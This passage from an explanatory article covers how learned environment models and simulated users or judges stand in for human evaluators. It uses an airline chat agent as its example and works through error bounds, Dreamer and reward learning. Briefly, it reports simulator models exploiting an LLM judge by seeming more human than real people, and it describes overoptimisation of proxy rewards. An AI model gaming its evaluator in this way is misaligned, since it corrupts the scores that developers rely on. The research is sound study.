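# How accurate learned environment models are when they stand in for human evaluators

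## Environment models and simulated evaluators

An environment model is a learned predictor of what follows an action. An AI agent, a program that acts in steps rather than answering once, produces a record of what it observed, what it did and what happened next. Engineers can fit a model to that record, then train or test the agent inside the model instead of in the real environment. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) dates this practice to Dyna, a design Sutton published in 1990. The practice's best-known successes since then are in board games, video games and control tasks.

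Some environments include a person who answers, rates or approves. A model of such an environment has to predict that person's judgement as well as how the rest of the environment behaves. A simulated evaluator is any learned model that stands in for human judgement. The main kinds are reward models, which output a score; LLM judges, which are large language models that grade another system's output; and user simulators, which play the human side of a conversation and sometimes also rate it.

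### A customer-service agent and its modelled customer

Suppose an airline wants an agent to handle flight changes by chat. τ-bench, a public benchmark of airline and retail requests, closely resembles this case. Each task consists of a customer's goal and constraints, a database, and company policies that the agent must follow. A language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark in detail.

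The state is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next. For the airline it includes the booking database and the conversation so far, and also what the customer wants and how much patience she has left, which the agent cannot see. The part that the agent does see is its observation. An action is a message to the customer or a call to the booking system, and the policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. (The company's policies on refunds are a different thing, and an unlucky clash of words.) A reward is a number that scores a step. Running a policy from the first message to the last produces a rollout, and the return of the rollout is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

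$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a five-star rating twenty steps away counts for about 82% of its full value. Regret is how far a policy's return falls short of the best available policy's return. The interaction history is the airline's log of observations, actions, and what followed, including customers' replies and ratings.

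An environment model consists of a dynamics model, which predicts the next state or observation, and a reward model, which predicts the score. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) adds a model of the tasks themselves, which for the airline means the mix of requests that customers bring. Yang treats the user simulator as the dynamics model in service work, because the uncertainty there comes from people rather than physics. The reward is a prediction of the customer's satisfaction or of whether the problem was solved. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based models, also treats a user's reply as a predicted next state, just like a webpage or a terminal output.

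A customer's replies are part of the dynamics, and her ratings are part of the reward. A model can predict one correctly and the other incorrectly. For example, it might correctly predict that the customer will write "no thanks, I'll keep my flight" but predict four stars when she would give one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore score the two roles separately. The same person also need not fill both roles. In τ-bench, a program computes the reward by comparing the final database with the expected one, so the modelled customer can shape the conversation without grading it.

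A user's reply can belong to both the environment's dynamics and its reward. A customer who writes "fine, do that" moves the conversation forward and also approves the agent's proposal. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) builds a satisfaction score from such replies by adding the user's acceptances and the decision to stop, then subtracting corrections and rejections. If a simulated customer gives in too easily, the error in the dynamics also inflates the reward.

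### Training a system and measuring one

The airline can use its modelled customer to train the agent or to evaluate a finished one, and these uses place different demands on the model. A finished agent doesn't change while the model scores it, but during training the agent's policy keeps shifting towards whatever raises the proxy reward, the score that the learned model gives. The true reward, the score that the airline actually wanted, plays no part in the updates. As the agent changes, it steers conversations into situations that the interaction history doesn't cover (distribution shift), and beyond some point further gains in proxy reward can lower the true reward (overoptimisation).

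Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, define separate objectives for simulators that train conversational agents and simulators that evaluate them. A training simulator should act as real users would in the same dialogue situation, while an evaluation simulator should predict how well the agent performs with real users. They found several pairs of simulators in which one did better on the training objective and the other on the evaluation objective, so a simulator that is good for evaluation may be poor for training.

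Choosing the candidate with the highest predicted score is a mild form of training, and it favours candidates whose scores the model overstates. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested this on two simulated locomotion tasks by letting a learned model choose from pools of 8 to 32 policies. On the walking task, the normalised regret of the chosen policy rose from 0.047 to 0.083 as the pool grew. On the running task, regret was tiny throughout and fell, so the effect is not universal.

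The obvious reason to replace human evaluators with a model is to save money. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 participants to play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, all with one agent. At that rate, comparing nine agents would take 4,455 conversations, and each revised agent would need another 495.

Speed matters most in training. Yang points out that when feedback arrives late, the policy has already been updated many times, so the feedback describes an outdated version of the agent, and the usual statistical corrections for the mismatch become unstable. Simulation also makes comparisons repeatable, because an experimenter can present the same modelled customer to two agents, whereas a real customer has already had the first conversation when the second begins. It also keeps half-trained agents away from live accounts, where they could do harm.

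### Four meanings of "accurate"

People who call an environment model accurate may mean any of four things, and a model can pass one test while failing another.

An environment model is accurate on the next step if, given the state and the agent's action, it predicts an observation or score close to the real one. For a physical system, the error is the distance between the two. The error is harder to define for a simulated customer, because many different replies would be equally plausible. Bernard and Balog suggest comparing distributions instead. For example, after the agent asks for a booking number, one can compare how often real and modelled customers supply it, ask why, or change the subject.

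A model can be accurate in the sense of having a **small error in predicted return**. This error is $|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)|$, where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true return and $\hat J(\pi)$ is the return the model predicts. The error depends on the policy, so a model may be accurate about the airline's current agent and badly wrong about next month's.

A model with small next-step error can still have large return error. Suppose conversations last twenty turns and the modelled customer gets nineteen of them exactly right. At the remaining turn, the agent asks for a $75 change fee, which four in ten real customers refuse to pay but the modelled customer always pays. Averaged over turns, the model errs 2% of the time. But if the reward is 1 for a completed change and 0 otherwise, the model predicts a 100% success rate when the real rate is 60%. Conversely, a modelled customer can differ from the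 real one at nearly every turn, for example by giving a surname instead of a booking number and complaining in different words, and still reach the same outcome.

The effect of a model's prediction error depends on where the error falls. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs two extreme cases mathematically. In one, an arbitrarily small error in the predicted transitions reverses the ranking of two actions. In the other, the predicted next states never match the real ones, yet every policy has exactly the right value because the error changes nothing that affects reward.

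**Correct ranking of agents.** Often the airline only wants to know which agent is better. The usual measure is Kendall's τ (unrelated to the benchmark), which is the share of agent pairs that the model orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. It ranges from −1 to 1. The invented figures below show average returns for three agents with real customers and with two customer models.

| Agent | Real customers | Generous model | Close model |
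|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The generous model overstates every return by 0.15 but ranks the agents perfectly (τ = 1). The close model is never off by more than 0.03, but it ranks C above B (τ = 0.33), so an airline that relies on it picks the wrong agent, with a regret of 0.05. Errors smaller than half the gap between two agents' true returns cannot swap their ranking. Larger errors can, depending on whether they are in the same direction.

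Ariq and Ahmad work out this cancellation in general and then look for it in practice. Across 45 policies per task, their learned model reached a Kendall's τ of 0.962 on running and 0.800 on walking, and on both tasks the errors of related policies partly cancelled. However, a simulator that ranks agents correctly can still misstate how much better one is than another. In an example from Bernard and Balog, two agents score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator puts them at 0.15 and 0.25, another at 0.05 and 0.8. Both simulators rank the agents correctly, but the second would badly mislead somebody deciding whether the better agent justifies its price.

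Agreement with individual people means that the model predicts what a particular customer would say and how she would rate the result. Suppose half the airline's customers want the cheapest flight and half want the fastest, and the model swaps their preferences. An agent that offers everyone the cheapest flight satisfies half of the real customers and half of the modelled ones, so the model gets the average exactly right while being wrong about every customer. The error shows up only when the airline tries an agent that uses each customer's past bookings to tailor its offer. That agent satisfies all of the real customers and none of the modelled ones, so the model ranks the best agent last.

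Matching a population is a weaker result than matching its individual members, but many studies report population statistics. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes how a simulator can look good on average for both naturalness and task coverage even though each conversation achieves one at the expense of the other, leaving none of them usable. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) trains a separate simulator for each person and tests it on held-out sessions by that person.

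Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six user simulators on 351 real sessions. They scored each simulator on how well it reproduced a reference ranking of nine agents, how closely it resembled the user population, and how faithfully it simulated individual users. No simulator led on all three measures. The simulator most faithful to individuals scored 84 out of 100 on that measure but 42 on ranking, while the one that ranked agents best scored 57 on ranking and 74 on faithfulness to individuals. Language models did much of the labelling behind these indices, so the exact scores deserve less weight than the change in the simulators' order from one measure to another.

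### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theorem about model error holds wherever its assumptions hold, a guarantee no experiment can give. But it usually provides only an upper bound on the error, which may be far above the actual error. Timor and colleagues checked their bound on return error in 525 artificial configurations. It held in all of them but overstated the actual error by a median factor of about 65. Their assumptions include deterministic dynamics and limits on how sharply outcomes can change with small changes in the state. Nobody has shown that either assumption holds for the behavior of an annoyed airline customer, for example.

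Controlled experiments can measure a model's actual errors because the experimenter usually has the "true" environment as well and can compare the model's returns with the true ones. However, that environment is typically a program rather than a human evaluator. Small experiments also do not rule out other explanations. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a model on one navigation task. Planning success with a nearby goal rose from 78% to 84% to 94% as next-step error fell, but with a distant goal the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions. This result refutes the claim that next-step accuracy always carries over to long plans, but it does not show what caused the reversal, because the versions also differed in how much past context they took in.

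Only a comparison with real people can test whether a simulated evaluator agrees with them, and it shows this only for the people and setting studied. Zhou, Sun and colleagues' participants were mostly English-speaking, lived in the United States, and were acting out someone else's travel problem. People also disagree with one another, which limits how much agreement can be expected from a model. In that study, separate groups of humans scored 92.7 against each other on a 100-point index of likeness to human users.

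Customers of deployed systems have their own flights and money at stake, which no role-play can imitate. But an airline that launches a new agent may change its fares and staffing in the same month, so it cannot isolate the agent's effect unless it keeps the old agent running for a random share of customers. Companies also choose which failures to publish. Observations from deployment can prove that a failure happens outside the laboratory, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens and whether the dynamics model or the reward model caused it.

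## How the models are learned from interaction histories

The simplest way to learn an environment model is to count. Suppose the airline pulls every logged conversation in which the agent had just told a customer about the $75 change fee, then tallies what the agent did next and how the customer responded. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Agent's next action | Completes the change | Gives up | Asks for a person | Total |
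|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks her to confirm | 120 | 60 | 20 | 200 |
| Offers a $20 voucher | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Waives the fee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated probability of each outcome is its share of the row:

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{N(s, a, s')}{N(s, a)}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of those times that state $s'$ followed. After a request to confirm, the model predicts a completed change with probability 0.60, a lost customer with probability 0.30 and a request for a person with probability 0.10. The reward model can also be a table, with the average logged score for each state-action pair.

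The model predicts a whole conversation by chaining rows together. Suppose a completed change earns a reward of 1, and half the customers who ask for a person eventually complete it. Without discounting, the predicted return is 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.65 for a request to confirm and 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.75 for a voucher.

The voucher's lead is based on ten conversations. If two of the seven buyers had given up instead, its predicted return would be 0.55 and the model would recommend against it. The waived fee has no estimate because zero divided by zero is undefined. An engineer can add one imaginary observation to every cell, which gives each outcome a probability of one third, but that probability is the engineer's assumption and contains no information about the airline's customers.

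### From tables to neural networks

Counting fails once there are many states. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a booking already make more than a million combinations, and the text of a conversation almost never repeats. A neural network replaces the table with a function whose parameters, $\theta$, are shared across all states, so a record of one conversation also changes the predictions for similar ones. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write such a model as a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation and the reward. Leaving out the observation, the usual training loss is

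$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to what happened. If a network could store a separate prediction for every state and action, minimising this loss would reproduce the fractions in the table.

The agent rarely sees the full state, so in practice the network takes the interaction history as input. In text environments, engineers can train it to predict either the whole next state or only the change. Li and colleagues find that predicting the change suits webpages, where a click typically alters only a few elements of a page that is thousands of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process).

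Unlike the table, a network will produce a prediction for the waived fee. The prediction may be good if the log contains similar concessions, but the output doesn't show whether it is well supported or a guess. A partial remedy is to train several networks on the same data and treat differences between their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the planning method PETS builds such uncertainty into an agent's plans.

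### Alternating real and imagined experience

Dyna, Sutton's 1990 design, interleaves learning from the environment with learning from the model:

1. The agent takes one real step and records the result.
2. It updates its estimate of how good that action was.
3. It updates the environment model with the same record.
4. It returns to situations from its records, uses the model to generate what would follow an action there, and updates its estimates from those imagined results. It repeats this step several times before acting again.

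Real and imagined steps use the same update. In the common version,

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If the estimate for a voucher is 0.50 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, an imagined conversation that ends in a completed change raises the estimate to 0.55. With ten imagined steps per real one, 1,000 real messages yield 10,000 further updates, although all of them draw on the same 1,000 records.

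Dyna corrects some of the model's mistakes automatically. If the model overrates an action, the policy takes that action in the real environment, and the disappointing result is added to the data the model learns from. If the model underrates an action, the policy avoids it, so the mistake can last indefinitely unless the agent sometimes experiments. Errors can also build up over long imagined rollouts, because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. MBPO, a later method in the same family, limits this by keeping its rollouts short.

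### Dreamer and learned states

When observations are images, predicting every pixel wastes computation on details that don't affect decisions. The Dreamer systems learn a compact code for each observation and predict the next code. An earlier system, PlaNet, used such predictions to plan its next action, while Dreamer trains a policy on them. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV2 replaced continuous codes with categorical ones and played Atari games, and DreamerV3 made changes that let the same training settings work across very different tasks.

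Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3. Its central equations are

$$h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t), \qquad \hat r_t \sim p_\phi(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

An encoder turns the current image into a code $z_t$, and a recurrent network keeps a running summary $h_t$ of earlier codes and actions. The dynamics predictor predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, before the image arrives. A separate reward predictor uses both $h_t$ and $z_t$. The training loss penalises errors in the reconstructed image and the predicted reward. It also penalises the difference between the predicted and actual code distributions, measured by KL divergence. The reconstruction penalty discourages the encoder from discarding information to make its codes easier to predict.

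DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined sequences of 16 steps, each starting from a recorded moment. At each step, the policy chooses an action and the dynamics predictor supplies the next code, without generating an image. A critic network estimates the return beyond the sixteenth step. The agent keeps acting in the real environment during this training, so the procedure resembles Dyna with learned codes in place of a table.

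In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 without interacting with the game, using 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play by paid contractors. The model first learns to predict video from past frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Next, it learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards, which the researchers took from logged game events such as obtaining an item. Finally, the policy improves through reinforcement learning (adjusting behaviour to raise reward) on rollouts that the model generates.

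The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of them, compared with 11% for an imitation agent that started from a pretrained vision-language model. It obtained diamonds in 0.7%, and the researchers report that no earlier agent had done so from recorded data alone. To test the model itself, a human player attempted 16 tasks inside it and completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. However, the model's memory reaches back only 9.6 seconds. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that Dreamer 4's model is slower to sample from than its predecessors, but accurate enough to train a policy without mixing in real experience.

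### Learning a reward from comparisons

Minecraft records whether a player has mined a diamond, but a chat log doesn't show how good a reply was unless somebody judged it. Star ratings are one source of such judgments, but one customer may give four stars to a reply that another would give five. Many developers therefore show a person two outputs and record which one they prefer.

The standard way to turn these preference comparisons into scores comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Give each output a positive strength, and assume that the odds of a person preferring output A to output B equal the ratio of their strengths. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score we want to learn, then

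$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. A neural network computes $r$ from the conversation and the reply. Training it means choosing parameters that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the following sum over comparisons:

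$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose reply A explains the change fee and reply B only states it. The network currently scores them 1.2 and 0.4, so it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. If the person does prefer A, the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If she prefers B, the loss is $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$, so the less likely answer produces a loss about three times as large.

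Training uses the slope of the loss to adjust the network. After a vote for A, the slope is −0.31 with respect to A's score and +0.31 with respect to B's. If we adjust the scores directly with a step size of 0.5, A rises to 1.355 and B falls to 0.245, which raises the predicted probability to 0.75 and lowers the loss to 0.28. In a real network, each step changes shared parameters, so it also changes the scores of other replies.

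This loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so adding 3 to both changes no prediction. The amount added could differ from one conversation to the next, so a reply that scores 2 in one conversation is not necessarily better than a reply that scores 1 in another.

The loss also pools people's preferences unless the network's input identifies who is judging. If 60 of 100 customers prefer A, the best-fitting difference is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The difference would be the same if 100 identical customers each chose A 60% of the time, or if 60 always wanted A and 40 always wanted B. An airline that wants to tailor its offers needs to know which case it has.

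### Language models as simulated users

A language model can play a customer without any training on the airline's logs. An engineer writes a profile of a customer, such as a traveller who wants the cheapest flight and dislikes fees, and instructs the model to reply as that person. The engineer can take the profile from the interaction history, but the model's parameters do not change.

Most models used to simulate users were trained as assistants, and that training conflicts with the user's role. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), simulated users asked an assistant a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked them for the answer. Assistant models prompted to play the user dropped the role and tried to answer in roughly 20% to 60% of cases. They also rarely ended conversations when the real user had. Explicit instructions to write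 briefly, spread information over several turns and make occasional typos did not fix these problems, and larger assistants were not consistently better.

Naous and colleagues trained an alternative, UserLM, on 384,336 conversations between people and ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection. They reversed the usual roles, so the model learns to predict the human's messages. A conversation with three human messages gives four training examples, because the model must also learn to predict a marker that ends the conversation. They used another language model to write a short summary of each user's overall aim, which UserLM receives as an instruction. An experimenter can therefore specify the task and have UserLM generate the user's messages.

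The objective is the same log-likelihood as before, applied to each token of the user's message. Naous and colleagues report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 7 means about the same uncertainty as an even choice among seven tokens. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that UserLM had not trained on, the 8-billion-parameter version reached 7.4, while the best assistant model in that comparison reached 20.8.

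Simulated users brought 65 coding and mathematics tasks to GPT-4o, which scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic because UserLM behaves more like real users on most of their measures. But UserLM also added demands that weren't in the original task, such as a particular function name, far more often than the prompted models did. The test shows that a score can depend strongly on the simulator, but it doesn't show which score is right, because no real people did the same tasks for comparison.

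UserLM models a general audience. Suppose 60% of customers pay a change fee, but one customer has refused every fee in her last three conversations. Without her history, the model's best estimate is a 60% chance that she pays. If it then generates "ok, go ahead", the reply is plausible for customers in general but doesn't match her past behavior.

### Three rewards for imitating a person

Adding the person's earlier messages to the input may help the model learn individual habits. Researchers then must decide what counts as a good imitation, and they have tried at least three rewards. Suppose that after hearing about the fee, the real customer wrote "is that per person??".

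A log-probability reward depends on how probable the model considers that exact message. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, let the model write out some reasoning first, and reward reasoning that makes the real reply more probable. The version in later comparisons averages over tokens:

$$R(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, c, z)$$

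Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens of the real reply, $c$ is the conversation so far plus the information about the user, and $z$ is the reasoning. A four-token reply with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 gets a reward of −1.38. The reward gives no credit for a different message that the customer could just as easily have sent. The model doesn't learn that such messages are possible unless they appear in other examples.

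For a similarity reward, an LLM judge compares the content of the generated reply with that of the real one. "Does the fee apply to each passenger?" would score well, although this customer would never write it so neatly. In *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the model also generates descriptions of the user's state of mind, such as stance and emotion, and a judge scores whether these fit the real response.

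A "Turing" reward, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human, asks an LLM judge which of two replies the real user wrote. "ugh, another fee" might do very well, even though it doesn't ask the question that the customer asked. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, have the judge give a score $s$ from 1 (the real reply looks like the user's) to 7 (the generated one does), and convert it as follows:

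$$r_{\text{Turing}} = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

A score of 4, meaning that the judge cannot tell, earns a reward of 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. The researchers capped the reward because models in early trials learned to exploit the judge by seeming more human than the real people did. For each example, the model writes four replies, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the judge scores the replies 2, 4, 5 and 7, their rewards are 0.17, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.67, with an average of 0.50. Training then discourages the first reply, has no effect on the second and encourages the other two equally.

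These rewards also differ in how they treat variety. The log-probability objective is highest when the model's probabilities match the real ones, so with enough data a model should learn that 40% of similar customers refuse the fee. The similarity and Turing rewards score one reply at a time, so a model maximises its average reward by giving the highest-scoring reply every time. Suppose the judge gives payments a 5 and refusals a 4. A simulator that always pays gets an average reward of 0.67, while one that refuses 40% of the time, as real customers do, gets only 0.60. Training therefore favours the simulator that is wrong about refusals. A penalty for moving far from the starting model slows this down, and the cap removes the incentive when both replies score 5 or more.

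### The Turing-reward study

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared the three rewards using one 8-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned it on real user messages paired with generated reasoning, then trained a separate copy further with each reward. The data came from PRISM chats and Reddit discussions. For each user, the simulator received two to six earlier conversations or threads and a short profile that another language model had written from them. They tested on people who were not in the training data.

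On both datasets, an LLM judge from a different company than the training judge was least able to tell the Turing-trained model from real users. That model matched the similarity-trained model on content. The log-probability version did worse than both on the judge's human-likeness measure, so the researchers left it out of their test with people.

For that test, they recruited 360 participants, 60 for each combination of dataset and model. Each participant read the histories of ten users and, for each user, chose which of two replies the real person had written. The table gives the share of choices that went to the model, with 95% confidence intervals:

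| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.41 ± 0.05 |
| Similarity reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| Turing reward | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |

The Turing-trained model did significantly better than both alternatives on chat (p = 0.044 against fine-tuning and 0.022 against the similarity reward). On Reddit, it beat fine-tuning but not the similarity reward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues treat a model as better when participants pick its replies more often, but a perfect copy of the user would be picked a 0.50 share of the time, because participants could only guess. All three models were already close to 0.50 on chat, and the Turing-trained one exceeded it, meaning people picked its replies more often than the real ones.

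The human test also does not fully measure how well the simulator matches individual users, because participants judged whether a reply was believable, and a believable reply can make a different request from the real one. In one chat example, the real user changed the subject while every model stayed on it. When the researchers gave the simulator only the written profile, without the earlier messages, its Turing scores stayed about the same but its similarity to the real replies fell. They conclude that the profile captures enough of a user's style for the simulator to seem human but does not help it reproduce what the user said. They generated one reply per test case, so the results cannot show whether the simulator reproduces the range of replies real users would give.

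None of these rewards teaches the simulator to rate an agent, which takes separate evidence of how satisfied customers are.

### What the logs leave out

The empty row in the airline's table is a problem for every method above. The old agent never waived the fee, so two populations of customers who differ only in how they respond to a waiver would produce the same log. No learning method could tell them apart from the log alone, and more conversations with the old agent would not help. A neural network fills the gap by extrapolating, and a pretrained language model fills it with whatever it learned about people and fees in earlier training.

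A model learned from logs can be wrong even about actions that appear in them. Suppose the old agent offered vouchers only to customers who sounded annoyed enough to leave. The 70% success rate then applies to those customers, and a new agent that offers vouchers to everyone may have a quite different rate. Adding mood to the state helps if the log records it, but the model still has no examples of calm customers receiving a voucher.

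Preference comparisons are also limited to the replies people were shown. Similarly, UserLM learned from people's conversations with ChatGPT, so it may predict less accurately how they would treat an assistant that behaves differently.

When Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap left out all videos of the Nether, an underworld of lava and red rock in Minecraft, their model generated poor footage of it. Half of the training sequences in the later phases showed players succeeding at a task, and the researchers also kept these out of the dynamics model's training to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". If the airline trained its customer model only on conversations that ended in a sale, the modelled customer would nearly always buy.

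Li and colleagues describe projects that gather broader records by sending expert, ordinary or even random agents into a real environment. Random clicking does little harm on a test website, but an airline could hardly give its customers random answers. Another project, Simia, avoids the real environment by having a language model play the user, the agent and the environment. It has produced more than 90,000 artificial transitions from a handful of examples. If the airline used such data, it would be filling the gaps in its records with the language model's guesses about customers.

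The other response is to keep the policy close to the records. Dreamer 4 penalises its policy for departing from imitation of human players, and methods such as MOPO and COMBO train conservatively on fixed data. This reduces the harm from errors in unfamiliar situations, but it also discourages the agent from trying anything new. For example, the airline would have to waive the fee for some customers to find out whether doing so wins them back.

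## Theorems on model error, data and policy performance

Any customer model learned from the airline's logs will contain errors, and the airline needs to know how far they can distort an agent's predicted return. The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002 in work on how agents should explore. If the model's error in each predicted step is limited, the lemma gives a limit on the error in predicted return.

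### From one-step error to error in return

Suppose that the model and the real environment have the same states and actions, and that every reward lies between 0 and 1. In each state, the model's expected reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$. Its next-state probabilities are wrong by at most $\epsilon_T$, the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. For example, if 60% of customers pay the change fee and the model predicts 65%, then paying and not paying are each off by 0.05, and the total is 0.10. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma as

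$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the real return of policy $\pi$ starting from state $s$, and $\hat V^\pi(s)$ is the return that the model predicts.

To derive it, let $D$ be the largest gap between the two returns in any state. A return is the current reward plus the discounted return from the next state. The current reward adds at most $\epsilon_R$ to the gap. The model also sends up to $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability to the wrong next states, and because no return exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, this adds at most $\gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$. From the next state onwards the gap is again at most $D$, discounted by $\gamma$. Therefore

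$$D \le \epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D$$

and solving for $D$ gives the lemma.

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. It is 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The effect of reward error on the estimated return grows in proportion to this horizon. The effect of transition error grows with its square, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to make a mistake and each mistake affects more of the remaining reward.

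Lobel and Parr found that the lemma exaggerates this compounding. The recursion lets the model misplace a fresh share of the total probability at every step, even though a conversation that has already gone off course can't do so a second time. They instead track how much the real and modelled state distributions still overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$, so with 5% misplaced per step, at least 36% remains after twenty steps. Their bound is

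$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

The table compares the two bounds for $\epsilon_R = 0.05$ and $\epsilon_T = 0.10$.

| Discount factor | Largest possible return | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 500 | 84 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the original lemma allows an error five times the largest possible return, so it is uninformative. The newer bound is always below the largest possible return, but it still allows an error of up to 84 out of 100. It can't be improved without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it exactly. In an airline version of that case, a real customer stays satisfied forever and earns the agent a reward of 1 per turn, while the modelled customer earns it slightly less and has a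 5% chance at each turn of leaving permanently.

The arithmetic is simpler when a conversation has a fixed length and receives one score at the end. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that the error in the predicted score is then at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{eval}} + \min\{1,\, H\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}\}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ is the one-step simulation error, $\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$ is the evaluator's average error, and scores run from 0 to 1. With twenty turns, a simulation error of 0.02 and an evaluator error of 0.05, the predicted score could be off by 0.45. At fifty turns the bound is vacuous. The average that defines $\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$ runs over the outcomes that the simulator generates, so testing a reward model on real conversations alone would not measure it.

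### Choosing a policy inside the model

The simulation lemma concerns one policy run in two environments, but an airline that trains an agent inside the model wants to know how much worse the resulting policy performs in reality than the best policy would. Lobel and Parr show that this regret is at most twice the error bound, because the model may understate the best policy's return and overstate the trained policy's, and the two errors add. At $\gamma = 0.9$ in the table, the regret could be as high as 6.9 out of 10.

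In practice, the airline can't estimate $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ from logs in which nobody ever waived the fee, because they are worst cases over all states and actions. The survey gives a second version of the lemma that uses the model's average error on the kind of data in the log, which the airline can estimate from held-out records. This version adds a term for how differently the new policy and the old one behave. That term is zero for the agent that produced the log and grows as training changes the agent, so the guarantee is weakest for the policies that the airline most wants to assess.

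### Separate terms for dynamics and reward

The 2026 version by Timor and colleagues measures transition error as a distance. It treats states and actions as points in space and assumes deterministic dynamics, so each action in each state has a single outcome. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ be the largest distance between a predicted next state and the real one, and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ the largest error in a predicted reward. The lemma also uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input. They are $L_f$ for the dynamics, $L_r$ for the reward and $L_\pi$ for the policy. Let $m = 1+L_\pi$. If $\gamma m L_f < 1$, then

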